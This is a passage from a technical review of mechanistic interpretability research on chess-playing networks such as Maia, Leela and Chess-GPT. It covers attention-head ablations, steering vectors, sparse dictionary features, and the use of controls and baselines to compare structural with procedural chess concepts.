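A similar question about what a causal effect is really evidence of arose in work on Maia-3, the network that imitates human players. Litman (2026), in *Fork Around and Find Out Part 2*, studied knight forks in its smallest version, which has 5 million parameters and eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, with eight attention heads each. In every position, a knight could attack the king and queen at once without capturing anything or being open to capture. Litman read the score of the forking move after each step of the network. (A score here is the raw number that the network later turns into a probability. Raising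 one move's score by 1 multiplies its probability relative to every other move by about 2.7.)

The fork's score typically jumped at the attention step of layer 5, where it first crossed a chosen threshold in 92% of 500 forks. The scores of only 18% of second-best moves first crossed the threshold there, so layer 5 is not simply where the network selects good moves.

Litman then altered the positions to take the fork apart. When the queen was gone and the knight move only gave check, about 70% of the moves still crossed the threshold at layer 5. When the king stood elsewhere and the move only attacked the queen, 32% did. With neither, the figure was 6%. The scores *s* from the four versions also make it possible to ask whether the network treats a fork as more than the sum of its parts:

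*I* = *s*(fork) − *s*(check only) − *s*(queen attack only) + *s*(neither).

If the network simply adds a score for the check and another for the attack on the queen, *I* is zero. *I* stayed near zero through most of the network and rose to about 1.5 near the end. The fork's score therefore looks like a sum for most of the computation, although a dedicated fork feature could still exist in the last layers or in a form that can't be seen in these scores.

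Removing attention head 5 in layer 5 lowered the fork's score by 2.94 on average, which divides its probability relative to other moves by about 19. Removing any other head in that layer changed the score by at most 0.14. The fork stopped being the network's first choice in 62 of 100 positions when head 5 was removed, compared with at most 11 for any other head.

The head does not respond to forks in general. It looked like a fork detector, but every fork in the first test was also a knight move. Litman pointed this out and, in *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* (2026), tested pawn moves that fork a king and queen. Removing the head changed the score of these moves by only 0.10, and in the opposite direction.

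The head also does not respond equally to all knight moves. Litman removed the head and scored knight moves of several kinds. The moves were either the network's first choice or far down its list, and they either created a serious new threat or attacked nothing new. A negative number means the head had been supporting the move, and a positive number means the head had been suppressing it.

| Knight move | Attacks nothing new | Creates a serious threat |
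|---|---|---|
| Network's first choice | −0.30 | −0.67 |
| Low on the network's list | +0.78 | +0.27 |

The head also suppressed moves that attacked a queen without really threatening it (+0.56) and, less strongly, similar attacks on a rook (+0.13). Litman now describes the head as a "knight move auditor" whose most distinctive role is to suppress pointless knight moves.

The new description fits more of the evidence, but the table overstates how well the head distinguishes good moves from bad ones. Litman sorted the moves partly by the network's ranking, which the head helps to determine. Any component with a large effect on knight moves would therefore tend to appear to support those ranked highest and suppress those ranked lowest. Sorting the moves by an independent engine's evaluation alone would avoid this problem. The problem affects the difference between the two columns less, because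 the definition of a threat is based on the board.

The pawn forks served as a control here, as the placebo did in the pin study. In both cases the original edit had a real effect, but comparison with a broader class of positions or moves changed the interpretation of that effect.

### Deeper heads at higher ratings

Researchers can change the rating that Maia-3 imitates without changing any of its weights. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, also by Litman, ablated each of the 128 heads in a larger version, with 23 million parameters, at every rating from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100. (A head's label in this network does not refer to the same component as in the smaller one.) For each move, Litman calculated the average depth of the heads that mattered:

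*D* = Σ ℓ *m*ₗ / Σ *m*ₗ,

where ℓ is the number of a layer and *m*ₗ is the total change in the move's score, ignoring its sign, from removing that layer's heads one at a time.

Between ratings of 700 and 2500, *D* rose by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by pawns, rooks and bishops. It increased at each of the 18 steps for all four pieces, in positions where the fork was always the network's first choice. About half of the rise came between 700 and 1000, so the largest changes were between beginners and slightly better players.

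Average depth increased by 0.21 to 0.32 layers even for blunders that left a piece to be captured, which became less likely at higher ratings. The rise therefore did not come only from greater confidence in good moves. The network also kept using some of the same heads as ratings increased. One head in layer 2 contributed roughly the same amount to forks at every rating, while two heads in layers 5 and 7 became four to eight times more important for knight forks and accounted for 30% of the total effect by a rating of 2500.

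Litman compares this with a finding that human players plan further ahead as they gain expertise, but the puzzle results do not support a close parallel. For each type of puzzle, Litman measured how much more *D* rose for the solution than for the network's best other move. The excess was 0.15 layers for mate in one, 0.10 for mate in two and 0.12 for mate in three, with overlapping confidence intervals. If deeper layers were calculating further ahead, the longer mates should have depended on them more. The excess for the knight forks was 0.51, so the kind of move mattered much more than the length of the solution.

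*Playing Dumb* found that probes could read nearly the same facts about the board from Maia-2 at every skill level, so the researchers tested whether they could recover the better move from the activations it produces at low ratings. They retrained only the last layer, which turns 1,024 activations into move scores, separately for each of 71 concepts. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It reached 80.0% even when the new layer had been trained only on activations from the highest rating. A layer trained for one concept generally made play worse in positions chosen for other concepts, so the gain did not come from stronger play overall.

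They also strengthened sparse features associated with each concept, without retraining the network. This raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features. The proportion of moves that failed to deal with the concept, for instance by leaving a threatened piece where it was, fell from 93.7% to 48.6%. Sparse features therefore helped somewhat here, although they failed in Davis and colleagues' test. Strengthening the network's response to a real threat is easier than making it work from a false board, as that test required. The comparison with random features rules out the possibility that strengthening just any features would help. A placebo like the one in the pin study, such as features for a different threat, would test whether the improvement depends on the concept itself.

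### Why a tactic can be one direction

Pins and forks suit this kind of editing because each is either present in a position or absent. The edit adds a fixed vector to the activations, and the later layers, which training has already adapted to such facts, compute the response. The researcher can therefore strengthen the network's response to a fork without knowing how that response works.

In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) built edits of this kind for forks, pins and skewers (a skewer attacks a valuable piece so that it must move and expose another behind it). They used a Maia network that imitates players rated about 1500. For each tactic, they took 40 puzzles, found the changes to the activations that would most increase the probability of the right move, and averaged those changes into one vector. On new puzzles, the matching vector typically made the right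 move about 1.5 times as likely. With all three vectors active, the right move was about 2.2 times as likely.

That second result casts doubt on whether each vector isolates one tactic. Even the tactic that benefited least from the combination gained about 1.5 times as much from it as from its own vector alone. The vector for pins must help with forks, or the vector for forks with pins, perhaps because all three vectors partly encode a general preference for tactical moves.

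Poupart and colleagues also explain why the usual method of comparing average activations can fail for a course of action. They trained a network to cross a small grid by either of two routes, and then tried to make it prefer one. At the square where the routes divide, the network receives the same input whichever way it is about to go, so its activations **h** are the same and their difference is zero:

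**h**⁺ − **h**⁻ = **h** − **h** = 0.

The activations for the two routes differ only after the network has chosen between them. Adding the difference in average activations changed the network's probability of taking the upper route only from 43% to 41%. The paper's own method starts from the actions and looks for the change in activations that would make one step more likely than the other. It raised the probability to 82%. Anyone who tried to extract an endgame method by comparing successful and unsuccessful play from a single position would face the same difficulty as the averaging approach.

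Even this method produces one fixed vector, but an endgame technique requires different moves in different positions. For example, White is to move with a king on e3 and a pawn on d3. If Black's king is on d6, moving the White king to d4 takes the opposition and wins, while moving it to e4 only draws. If Black's king is on e6, moving to e4 wins and moving to d4 draws. Both moves are legal in both positions, and the same rule, "put your king opposite the enemy king", gives the right one each time.

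Suppose that a network gets both positions wrong. In Maia-2, the score of each move *a* is **w**ₐ · **h** + *b*ₐ, where **h** is the activations that reach the last layer. Adding a vector **v** to **h** with strength *α* changes the gap between the scores of the two king moves by

*α*(**w**_d4 − **w**_e4) · **v**,

which is the same number whatever the position. To correct the first mistake this number must be positive, and to correct the second it must be negative. No fixed vector at that layer can correct both.

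A vector added at an earlier layer might produce the right king move in each position, but only if the later layers already turned it into that move. For example, the vector might make the network give more weight to the opposition. This would strengthen a method the network already had, without revealing how the method works or changing any of its steps.

To change the method itself, an edit has to alter how the network's response depends on the position. The retrained layers in *Playing Dumb* do this in a limited way: they replace the weights **w**ₐ, so they can favour different moves for different activations. In the king-and-pawn ending, the edit would have to change the link between Black's king move and White's answer to it. It might also have to change whatever makes the network switch from manoeuvring its king to advancing the pawn once the king is on a key square. Altering one of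 these links should produce a predictable fault. For example, if a researcher reversed the rule for answering a sidestep, the network should fail only in the positions where that answer decides the game, and a tablebase could check each position.

Such an experiment would need the controls that were decisive for pins and forks. An obvious control is to edit a broader tendency, such as moving the king up the board. If that edit spoiled the same endings just as often, the component being tested would probably govern king moves in general, much as the supposed fork detector turned out to govern knight moves.

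## Sparse features found without labels

Most of the probes and edits described so far began with a concept chosen by a researcher. That could be one reason so much of the evidence is about structural concepts, which are easy to define and therefore easy to look for. Sparse dictionaries provide a partial check on this, because they are trained only on the network's activations. If a network had a unit for some endgame technique, it might appear in the dictionary even if no one had looked for it.

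### Training a dictionary

A layer with 512 activations may need to represent far more than 512 facts. It can do this by giving each fact its own direction in the activations and letting the directions overlap. Each activation then responds to many unrelated facts, but the overlap does little harm as long as only a few of the facts are true at once. A sparse autoencoder relies on this sparsity and rebuilds the activations from a few directions in a much longer list.

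Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, trained over 500 sparse autoencoders on the eight-layer version of Chess-GPT, using its activations after the sixth layer. The standard version computes

**f** = max(0, *E*(**x** − **b**) + **e**)

**x̂** = *D***f** + **b**,

where **x** holds the 512 activations and **f** holds the values of 4,096 or 8,192 features, none of them negative. Each column of the matrix *D* is one direction in the dictionary, so **x̂** is a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, **e** and **b** to minimise the average of

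‖**x** − **x̂**‖ + λ Σ *f*ᵢ.

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty like the one in the AlphaZero probes, pushes most features to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse.

The penalty also makes the active features smaller than they should be. Karvonen and colleagues reduced this problem by replacing *f*ᵢ in the penalty with *f*ᵢ raised to a power *p*, which they lowered from 1 to 0.2 during training. As *p* approaches 0, every active feature adds about the same amount to the penalty whatever its size, so the penalty approximates the number of active features. Training with a low *p* from the start tended to get stuck.

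A transcoder works on a step of the computation. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between squares or characters, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the numbers for each one separately. The transcoder learns to predict the feed-forward part's output **y** from its input **x**:

**z** = TopK(*E***x** + **e**)

**ŷ** = *D***z** + **b**.

TopK keeps the *K* largest values and sets the rest to zero. An autoencoder's features describe what a layer's activations contain, while a transcoder's describe which input patterns produce which changes in the output.

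### Grading features by rule

Researchers usually interpret a feature in an ordinary language model by reading the texts that activate it and guessing what they have in common. In chess, a program can check the guess on every position. Karvonen and colleagues wrote 768 yes-or-no functions for the location of pieces (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares), and others for properties such as pins, checks and the squares a player can move to. *Evaluating sparse autoencoders with board game models* reports that the program, using about 1,000 functions in total, found thousands of interpretable features without anyone reading examples.

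A feature counts as "on" when it exceeds a chosen fraction of its largest value. Precision is the share of "on" cases that have the property, and recall is the share of cases with the property in which the feature is on. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Karvonen and colleagues used this score in two measures. For coverage, they took the feature that best matched each property and averaged the scores:

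coverage = (1/|*G*|) Σ maxᵢ F1(*f*ᵢ, *g*),

where the sum runs over every property *g* in the list *G*. For board reconstruction, they used 1,000 games to find features that indicate a certain piece on a certain square with at least 95% precision. On 1,000 other games, they predicted that piece whenever one of those features was on, and scored the predicted board against the real one.

| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
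|---|---|---|
| Best dictionaries, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Best dictionaries, network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Reconstruction is much higher than coverage because many features respond to a combination of pieces, such as a White pawn on e4 and a White knight on f3. Such a feature reliably indicates both pieces but does not activate in most positions that have only one of them, so its F1 score for either piece is low. Several such features together can still reveal most of the board.

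Some gap is expected because the probes are trained on the labels. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the dictionaries miss some of the information in the activations. Such missing information would also help explain why Davis and colleagues edited a model's board much more successfully through probes than through sparse features.

The scores exclude pieces that are still on their starting squares. Including them raises the reconstruction score of a dictionary trained on the first layer from 0.01 to 0.52, even though that layer contains very little information about the board. Most pieces haven't moved early in a game, so a feature that tracks position in the text can predict much of the board. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, found no equivalent safeguard in the language-model benchmarks it covers.

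The scores for individual properties vary widely. The table gives F1 scores for a linear probe and for the best single feature.

| Property | Probe | Best feature | Best feature, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Player can capture en passant (a special pawn capture) | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Player has both bishops | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
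| Player can capture the queen | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| There is a pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The other columns can't be interpreted properly without the random-weights column. If a share *q* of positions has a property, a feature that is always on scores 2*q*/(1 + *q*), which is 0.82 when *q* is 70%. The 0.86 for a pair of bishops is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary found the concept. The dictionary alone probably doesn't explain the low scores for forks and pins, because probes do poorly on them too. Chess-GPT may not represent these tactics linearly at that layer.

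### Thirty features for check

A perfect score for check is less interesting than it seems, because move lists mark a check with "+", which Chess-GPT can read from the text. For *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, Kutasov and Steinberg spent five days studying 30 features from one dictionary that had scored as perfect classifiers of check.

Almost half of that dictionary's features responded mainly to one kind of character, such as the full stop after a move number or the "x" that marks a capture. Kutasov and Steinberg therefore believe that many of the 30 don't affect the model's prediction just before White moves, which is where Karvonen and colleagues tested them. Some of those active there respond only to particular kinds of check, such as one for checks by a knight and another for checks by a rook or queen from the side.

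Setting all 30 features to 30% of their largest values made the model much more likely to start its next move with "K" for king, even when the king was not in check. When Kutasov and Steinberg deleted the "+" from the text, the features almost never activated, although the king was still under attack. The share of the model's moves that were legal also fell, from about 100% to about 60%, which they consider too high for a model that had lost all information about the check.

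The features seem to depend more on the "+" than on the attack, and the model must have another way of representing the attack. Labeling positions from the board could not reveal this, because the "+" and the attack always occur together in ordinary games. Leela and Maia receive the board itself, so their features cannot depend on notation.

### Sparse replacements for Leela's layers

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, decomposed both parts of every layer in a 15-layer Leela network. They used transcoders for the feed-forward parts and a method called low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, for the attention parts. The value of a Lorsa feature on square *i* is

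*z*ᵢ = Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ (**w** · **x**ⱼ),

where **x**ⱼ holds the activations for square *j*, **w** picks out one quantity from them, and *A*ᵢⱼ sets how much of it square *i* receives. Each term in the sum is one square's contribution, so a researcher can see where the information came from as well as where it arrived.

Each layer has 16,384 features of each type, and 30 of each type are active per square. The replacements account for more than 60% of the variance in each part's output, so the features may miss a substantial share of the computation in the worst layers.

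Three chess players, two rated above 2000 and one above 1000, scored features from 1 to 5 for how consistently they responded to one kind of situation. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and the network's feed-forward neurons 2.05. The players saw Lorsa features without the contributing squares, which probably lowered those features' scores. On a separate scale for complexity, transcoder features averaged 2.25 and Lorsa features 2.54. Both kinds of feature were therefore much easier to interpret than neurons, but much of what the players could interpret was fairly simple.

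### High precision with low recall

Lin and colleagues also wrote rules for 21 features and checked them on samples of up to 1,000 activations each. These are some of the results:

| Where the feature is active | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy knight | 100% | 100% |
| Enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Squares that the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Square where the preferred move ends | 99.2% | 78.7% |
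| Square where the preferred move starts | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| Own rook or queen that a check would cost | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| Square where the enemy queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Squares of the same colour as the king's square | 100% | 8.6% |

The feature for the square where the preferred move starts has high precision but very low recall. Each position has only one such square, so a feature that activated at random would have a precision of about 1.6%. This feature's precision is 88.0%, so the description is clearly right about where it activates. But it activates on only about one in 59 such squares, so the network must mark the others in some other way.

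Lin and colleagues suggest that the dictionary often splits a concept into narrower ones. If this feature responded only when a rook was about to capture, every activation would fit the rule "start of the preferred move", but the feature would be off for most starting squares. Low recall doesn't prove that the concept was split, because a feature that activated on a random 1.7% of starting squares would score the same. A narrower rule that matched the feature with high precision and high recall would be much better evidence.

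High precision can also be weak evidence if a rule is often true by chance. Half of the board's squares have the same colour as the king's square, so a feature that activated at random would have 50% precision on that rule.

### A mate in one that Leela ranked second

Lin and colleagues built what they call reasoning pathways to find out how features combine to produce a move. They removed the active features one at a time and recorded how the move's probability changed. They kept the features with the largest effects, then removed each of these to see which later features depended on it.

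The main example is a position in which White's queen can checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7. A White bishop on d3 protects the queen there, and Black's knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from recapturing. This Leela network solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles without search, but here it gave the mate a probability of only 28.8%. It gave 35.8% to capturing the knight on g7 with a pawn and 26.1% to a queen capture on d7.

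Three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Blocking that link in all three lowered the mate's probability to 23.4%. Subtracting twice each feature's contribution lowered it to 0.7%, but this reverses the signal, a more drastic change than removing it.

Another feature marks the squares that the Black rook covers along its rank, and is active on g7 but not on h7. When Lin and colleagues copied its g7 value to h7, as though the rook defended the pawn there, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%, and several later features for queen attacks on h7 switched off. This is good causal evidence about a structural fact, because changing how the network represented one defender made the move less likely, as it should be if the rook defends h7.

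Their explanation of why Leela gave the mate a low probability is less convincing. Removing White's pawn from g2 raised that probability to 91.7%, and deleting only the feature that registers the pawn raised it to 90.6%. They conclude that the pawn makes the network evaluate its position as secure and therefore give less weight to a quick win. They traced part of the effect to a feature for queen exchanges, but steering that feature raised the mate's probability by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with about 62 for deleting the pawn feature, so most of the effect must come through other routes. The pawn also protects the queen and shelters the king, so removing it may actually make the alternatives to the mate worse.

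Lin and colleagues also applied the method to the knight sacrifice on g6 from the look-ahead experiments. Features for a rook attack were active on h4, where the rook would later give mate, and a Lorsa feature in the last layer carried this information back to g6. This supports the earlier finding in a larger Leela network, though with the same limits.

The pathways for two rival moves have little in common. Lin and colleagues took the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves and divided the number of shared features by the number that appeared in at least one set. The overlap averaged 7%, compared with 0.17% for random features. This is consistent with Leela assessing candidate moves mostly separately. Leela's design encourages this separation because it scores each move from that move's starting and target squares.

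### The first forty features of Maia-3

Lin and colleagues chose which features to present, so their list cannot show what is typical. Monroe and colleagues took a less selective sample from Maia-3. They trained a cross-layer transcoder on two of the middle layers, numbered 3 and 4, of an earlier version of the network. Features from layer 3 help to predict the feed-forward output of both layers:

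**ŷ**₃ = *D*₃₃**a**₃ + **b**₃₃

**ŷ**₄ = *D*₃₄**a**₃ + **b**₃₄ + *D*₄₄**a**₄ + **b**₄₄,

where **a**₃ and **a**₄ are the feature values from each layer. The sparsity penalty passes each value through the tanh function, which levels off, so a very active feature costs little more than a moderately active one.

Monroe and colleagues then annotated the first 20 features from each layer. The order of features is arbitrary, so this is close to a random sample of the 8,192. They described 38 of the 40 in the captions and called six of those uninterpretable. The others include features for an enemy knight pinned by a bishop, a square where a knight could give check, a square that pawns of both colours control, and a square from which a piece could block an enemy pawn. Some features made sense only once the researchers saw which square they were active on.

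Unlike Lin and colleagues, they did not check these descriptions by rule. Each description is based on the positions that activate the feature most strongly, so it may not hold when the feature is only weakly active.

### Choosing Maia-2's features with labels

*Playing Dumb* combined the two approaches by training a dictionary without labels and then using labels to choose features from it. The sparse autoencoder has 16,384 features, each with its own learned threshold, and its training minimises

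‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ × (number of active features).

For each concept, the researchers ranked features by how well their values separated positions with the concept from positions without it. They then multiplied the values of the top 1 to 20 features by a factor of 2 to 20, using training positions to choose these settings.

Strengthening these features made the network choose the best move far more often at the lowest ratings, but the gain shrank as the imitated rating increased. The share of best moves rose from 62.1% to 69.8% for ratings between 1400 and 1599, but only from 89.4% to 90.7% for ratings between 1800 and 1999. At levels where the network had originally chosen the wrong move, blunders fell from 52.5% to 32.1%, while strengthening random features reduced them only to 47.3%.

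Steering changed the accuracy of previously trained probes by less than one percentage point on average. It therefore changed how strongly the concepts influenced the move much more than how well probes could detect them. The method multiplies feature activations, so it can only strengthen features that are already active.

Labels also influenced the choice of dictionary. The researchers tried several sizes and penalties, and kept the version whose features best matched a separate set of 93 labelled concepts. Of these, 64 were piece locations and 29 were properties such as checks and open files. This selection favours dictionaries that represent structural concepts well, even though the training used no labels.

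### Which kinds of knowledge turn up

The table below sorts the 21 Leela features and the 38 Maia-3 features by their published descriptions. Some could fit more than one group, so the counts are approximate.

| Group | Leela, chosen for display | Maia-3, nearly unselected |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: which piece stands where | 3 | 4 |
| Movement and control of squares | 5 | 7 |
| Tactics, captures and threats | 8 | 11 |
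| Pawn structure and pawn advances | 0 | 7 |
| Endgame technique | 0 | 1, only partly interpretable |
| Other or mixed | 5 | 2 |
| Uninterpretable | 0 | 6 |

Both networks have many features in the detection, movement and tactics groups. The examples published for Chess-GPT, such as a knight on f3, a rook's threat to a queen and a pin, also belong to these groups. The Leela column probably lacks pawn features because of what Lin and colleagues chose to display, since the less selective Maia-3 sample has seven. The networks differ, however, so only a similar sample from Leela could confirm this.

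The single endgame entry is a Maia-3 feature that Monroe and colleagues describe as "miscellaneous key squares in endgames" and not fully interpretable. They don't say whether these include the key squares of king-and-pawn theory. Even if the feature does mark those squares, that is structural knowledge a technique would use, not the technique itself. Finding one endgame feature among 38 also doesn't show that such features are rare, because it is compatible with a true share of anywhere from under 0.1% to about 14% of the dictionary.

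The training positions may have made endgame features scarcer. Both Maia dictionaries were trained on game data that excluded moves made with less than 30 seconds left. Players in fast games often reach the endgame short of time, so this filter probably removed many endgame positions. Training also minimizes average error, and a feature that is useful only in rare positions reduces that average very little, so the dictionary is less likely to learn it.

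Some knowledge about endings may also be in a part of the network that a transcoder does not cover. Monroe and colleagues' transformers calculate the attention between two squares as

*score*ᵢⱼ = **q**ᵢ · **k**ⱼ / √*d* + *g*ᵢⱼ,

where **q**ᵢ and **k**ⱼ come from the activations on the two squares, *d* is their length, and *g*ᵢⱼ is a bias that the network generates from a summary of the whole board. In one head in the last layer of their Leela network, this bias covers many kinds of piece movement early in the game, but late in the game it mostly links squares that are a king's move apart.

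This fits the king's greater importance in endings and suggests that the network adapts its computation to the stage of the game. But Monroe and colleagues selected this one head as an example and did not test what happens without it. The map also shows only where a king could step next, not a method for reaching a key square.

The gap may also exist because people lack rules that describe what the later layers compute. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained a network on random legal games of Othello and replaced its feed-forward layers with transcoders that barely affected its accuracy. Simple combinations of hand-written board properties described 58.1% of the features in the first layer almost perfectly, but only 1.8% of those in the sixth and last layer. Zhang found the list of properties inadequate for 13% to 20% of features.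 The network had learned no strategy, so features for a chess technique could be even harder to describe.

A technique might also have no feature of its own, because each feature's value comes from a single position, while a technique involves answering the opponent's moves correctly until the result is secure. Poupart partly addressed this by pairing positions from different lines of play, but most dictionaries treat every position separately. Techniques may be easier to find in the links between features. Lin and colleagues have published pathways of such links for individual moves, mostly attacks, sacrifices and defences against mate, but none follows a plan from one move to the next.

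The gap is therefore poor evidence that the networks lack endgame knowledge. Leela's raw policy plays simple endings almost perfectly. Monroe and Chalmers found that their transformer could recognise a fortress, although the concept lists and published features don't describe one. None of these studies graded its features against the opposition or the key squares either. A few lines of code would define both, so researchers could run that test on the existing dictionaries.

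## Comparing structural and procedural concepts fairly

Researchers have found structural concepts in chess networks far more often than procedural ones. Part of that difference may come from the tests. Structural labels tend to be easier to determine from the board, more common and less dependent on future play, so a probe might score higher on them even if a network had learned both kinds equally well.

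### Labels that a piece count gives away

Take the label "rook ending", meaning that the only pieces left apart from kings and pawns are rooks. If *R* is the number of rooks and *M* is the number of queens, bishops and knights, a position is a rook ending exactly when

*R* − 5*M* > 0,

unless there are more than five rooks on the board. Both counts are sums of the network's inputs, so a linear probe can compute this label from the raw board. A high score at an inner layer would therefore show nothing about how the network plays rook endings, or even that it treats them as a category.

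The following figures are made up to show how this can distort a comparison. Suppose a researcher trains probes for two labels on a set of endings, half won and half drawn.

| Label (invented figures) | Probe on the input | Probe on activations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rook ending" | 99% | 99% | 0 points |
| "Won or drawn" | 70% | 90% | 20 points |

The network's layers removed two-thirds of the errors for the second label but added nothing for the first, although the activations alone suggest that the network contains more information about the first. The result for the second label is more interesting, but it still concerns an assessment, not a method of play.

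Piece counts can also inflate the score for "won or drawn", because a side with extra pawns usually wins. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, dealt with a similar problem. Its probes predicted which steps in a model's written reasoning would help the model answer directly, and earlier steps helped more often. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled only among steps at the same point in the reasoning. These probes could learn only that early steps tend to help. In chess, a researcher could shuffle "won" and "drawn" among positions with exactly the same pieces. Any advantage of the real probe over the shuffled one would have to come from where the pieces stand or whose turn it is.

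An untrained network is a further baseline, and Karvonen's results for Chess-GPT show why each label needs a separate one. In the 16-layer model, probes for the opponent's bishops and for empty squares had almost identical F1 scores, 0.996 and 0.997. On the untrained copy, the scores were 0.480 and 0.818. Training therefore raised the score for bishops much more than the score for empty squares, which can't be seen from the trained model's scores alone.

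An untrained baseline is needed to find out how much of a probe's accuracy comes from training. Pálsson and Björnsson concluded that such a baseline was not helpful in their work on Stockfish, but they were trying to predict how much a concept matters to playing strength. Subtracting the baseline slightly lowered the correlation between a linear probe's accuracy and a concept's importance, from 0.69 to 0.64.

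### What the probe learns by itself

A flexible probe can learn a task that the network has not. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that identified parts of speech from the activations of a language model called ELMo. For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar is no help with random tags, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which tag belongs to which word. They defined

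selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The neural probe was 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, but it could have achieved most of that accuracy by memorising words. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

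In their random control for AlphaZero, McGrath and colleagues drew a separate random number for each position. No probe can predict such a number for a position it has not seen, so this control cannot detect memorisation that carries over to the test set. A closer equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's task would attach the random label to something that recurs across positions. For example, a researcher could toss a coin for each of the 3,612 ways to place two kings on non-adjacent squares, and give the result to every position with that placement. If a probe learned these labels well, it might also be predicting "won or drawn" by memorising which king placements usually win.

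Control tasks also have a weakness. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting a language model scored 74.48% on a random part-of-speech task. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other evidence pointed the opposite way. The paper's explanation is that random labels do not guarantee that the activations are useless for the control task. Activations that identify each word clearly also make random tags easier to learn. A chess network that represents the kings' squares clearly would likewise lose selectivity on the coin-toss task. Selectivity is therefore safer for choosing between probes on the same activations than for ranking networks.

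### Rarity, time span and disagreement

Some concepts also occur much more often than others. Passed pawns, for example, are common, while mutual zugzwang is rare. Researchers usually balance a yes-or-no label so that half the examples have it, which makes accuracy easier to compare but hides how a probe would perform on positions from real games. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 90% of positions with a concept and 90% of those without it. If only one position in 100 has the concept, the probe will flag an average of 0.9 true cases and 9.9 false ones per 100 positions, so eleven of every twelve flags will be wrong. A comparison of passed pawns and mutual zugzwang should use the same number of training examples for each and report the expected share of false flags as well as accuracy.

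The labels also differ in how many future moves they depend on. Whether a pawn is passed depends only on the current board, a mate threat depends on one further move, and the result of an ending can depend on dozens. Comparing only passed pawns with won endings would confound the type of knowledge with the number of future moves involved. Including intermediate labels, such as a threat to win a piece in two or three moves, would show whether scores decline gradually as that number increases.

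There is also a philosophical reason to expect activations to reveal less about methods. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, which are usually inactive but can become active. He places occurrent attitudes in a neural network's activations and dispositional ones in its weights. Chalmers is writing about attitudes such as belief and desire, but endgame technique seems similar to the dispositional kind. A player who knows how to win with a rook still has this ability during the opening. A probe trained on one position's activations would at most detect whatever part of the technique the network is using there.

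Subjective labels limit the score a probe can reach. If two annotators each mislabel 10% of positions independently on a yes-or-no question, they will agree 82% of the time, and a probe that is always right will score only 90% against either of them. If the same probe scores 99% on a label defined by the rules, the nine-point gap is not evidence about the network. Researchers can avoid this problem by using tablebase results, or estimate it by having several people label the same positions.

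### Puzzles chosen for forcing play

The best evidence of look-ahead comes from positions that researchers chose as likely to show it. Jenner and colleagues say they do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and note that people can assess many positions without calculating. Their selection suited a test of whether look-ahead ever occurs, but the results are a poor estimate of how common it is.

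*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* indicates how much such a filter changes the sample. In a general set of Lichess puzzles, 57% of the forgotten puzzles (solved at an inner layer but not in the final output) involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. Among forgotten puzzles that passed the look-ahead filter, the share was 87.3%. About 77% of the correct first moves were checks and 78% were captures. The decisive moves in a king-and-pawn ending, by contrast, are mostly quiet king moves.

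If a researcher took structural labels from ordinary games and procedural ones from these puzzles, any difference in the results could come from the positions rather than the concepts. Sorting the puzzles by type, as Cruz did, at least shows whether a result depends on one type. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "streetlight interpretability" for the wider problem. Researchers have tended to choose tasks that are simple to define and study, which makes explaining an arbitrary task seem easier than it is.

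### Won endings that training may have cut short

A network could also be worse at endgame technique because its training included too little of it. McGrath and colleagues report that AlphaZero played 20% of its self-play games to the end. In the other 80%, a side resigned once its expected score fell to 5% or less.

This rule plausibly reduces the number of won endings in the training data, though that is an inference. Once a position is lost enough for the rule to apply, only one game in five continues, so the later stages of such wins could appear about a fifth as often as they would without resignation. Drawn endings would be much less affected, because a side heading for a draw has an expected score of around 50%. Structural concepts such as passed pawns appear throughout the game, so the rule would remove a smaller share of their examples.

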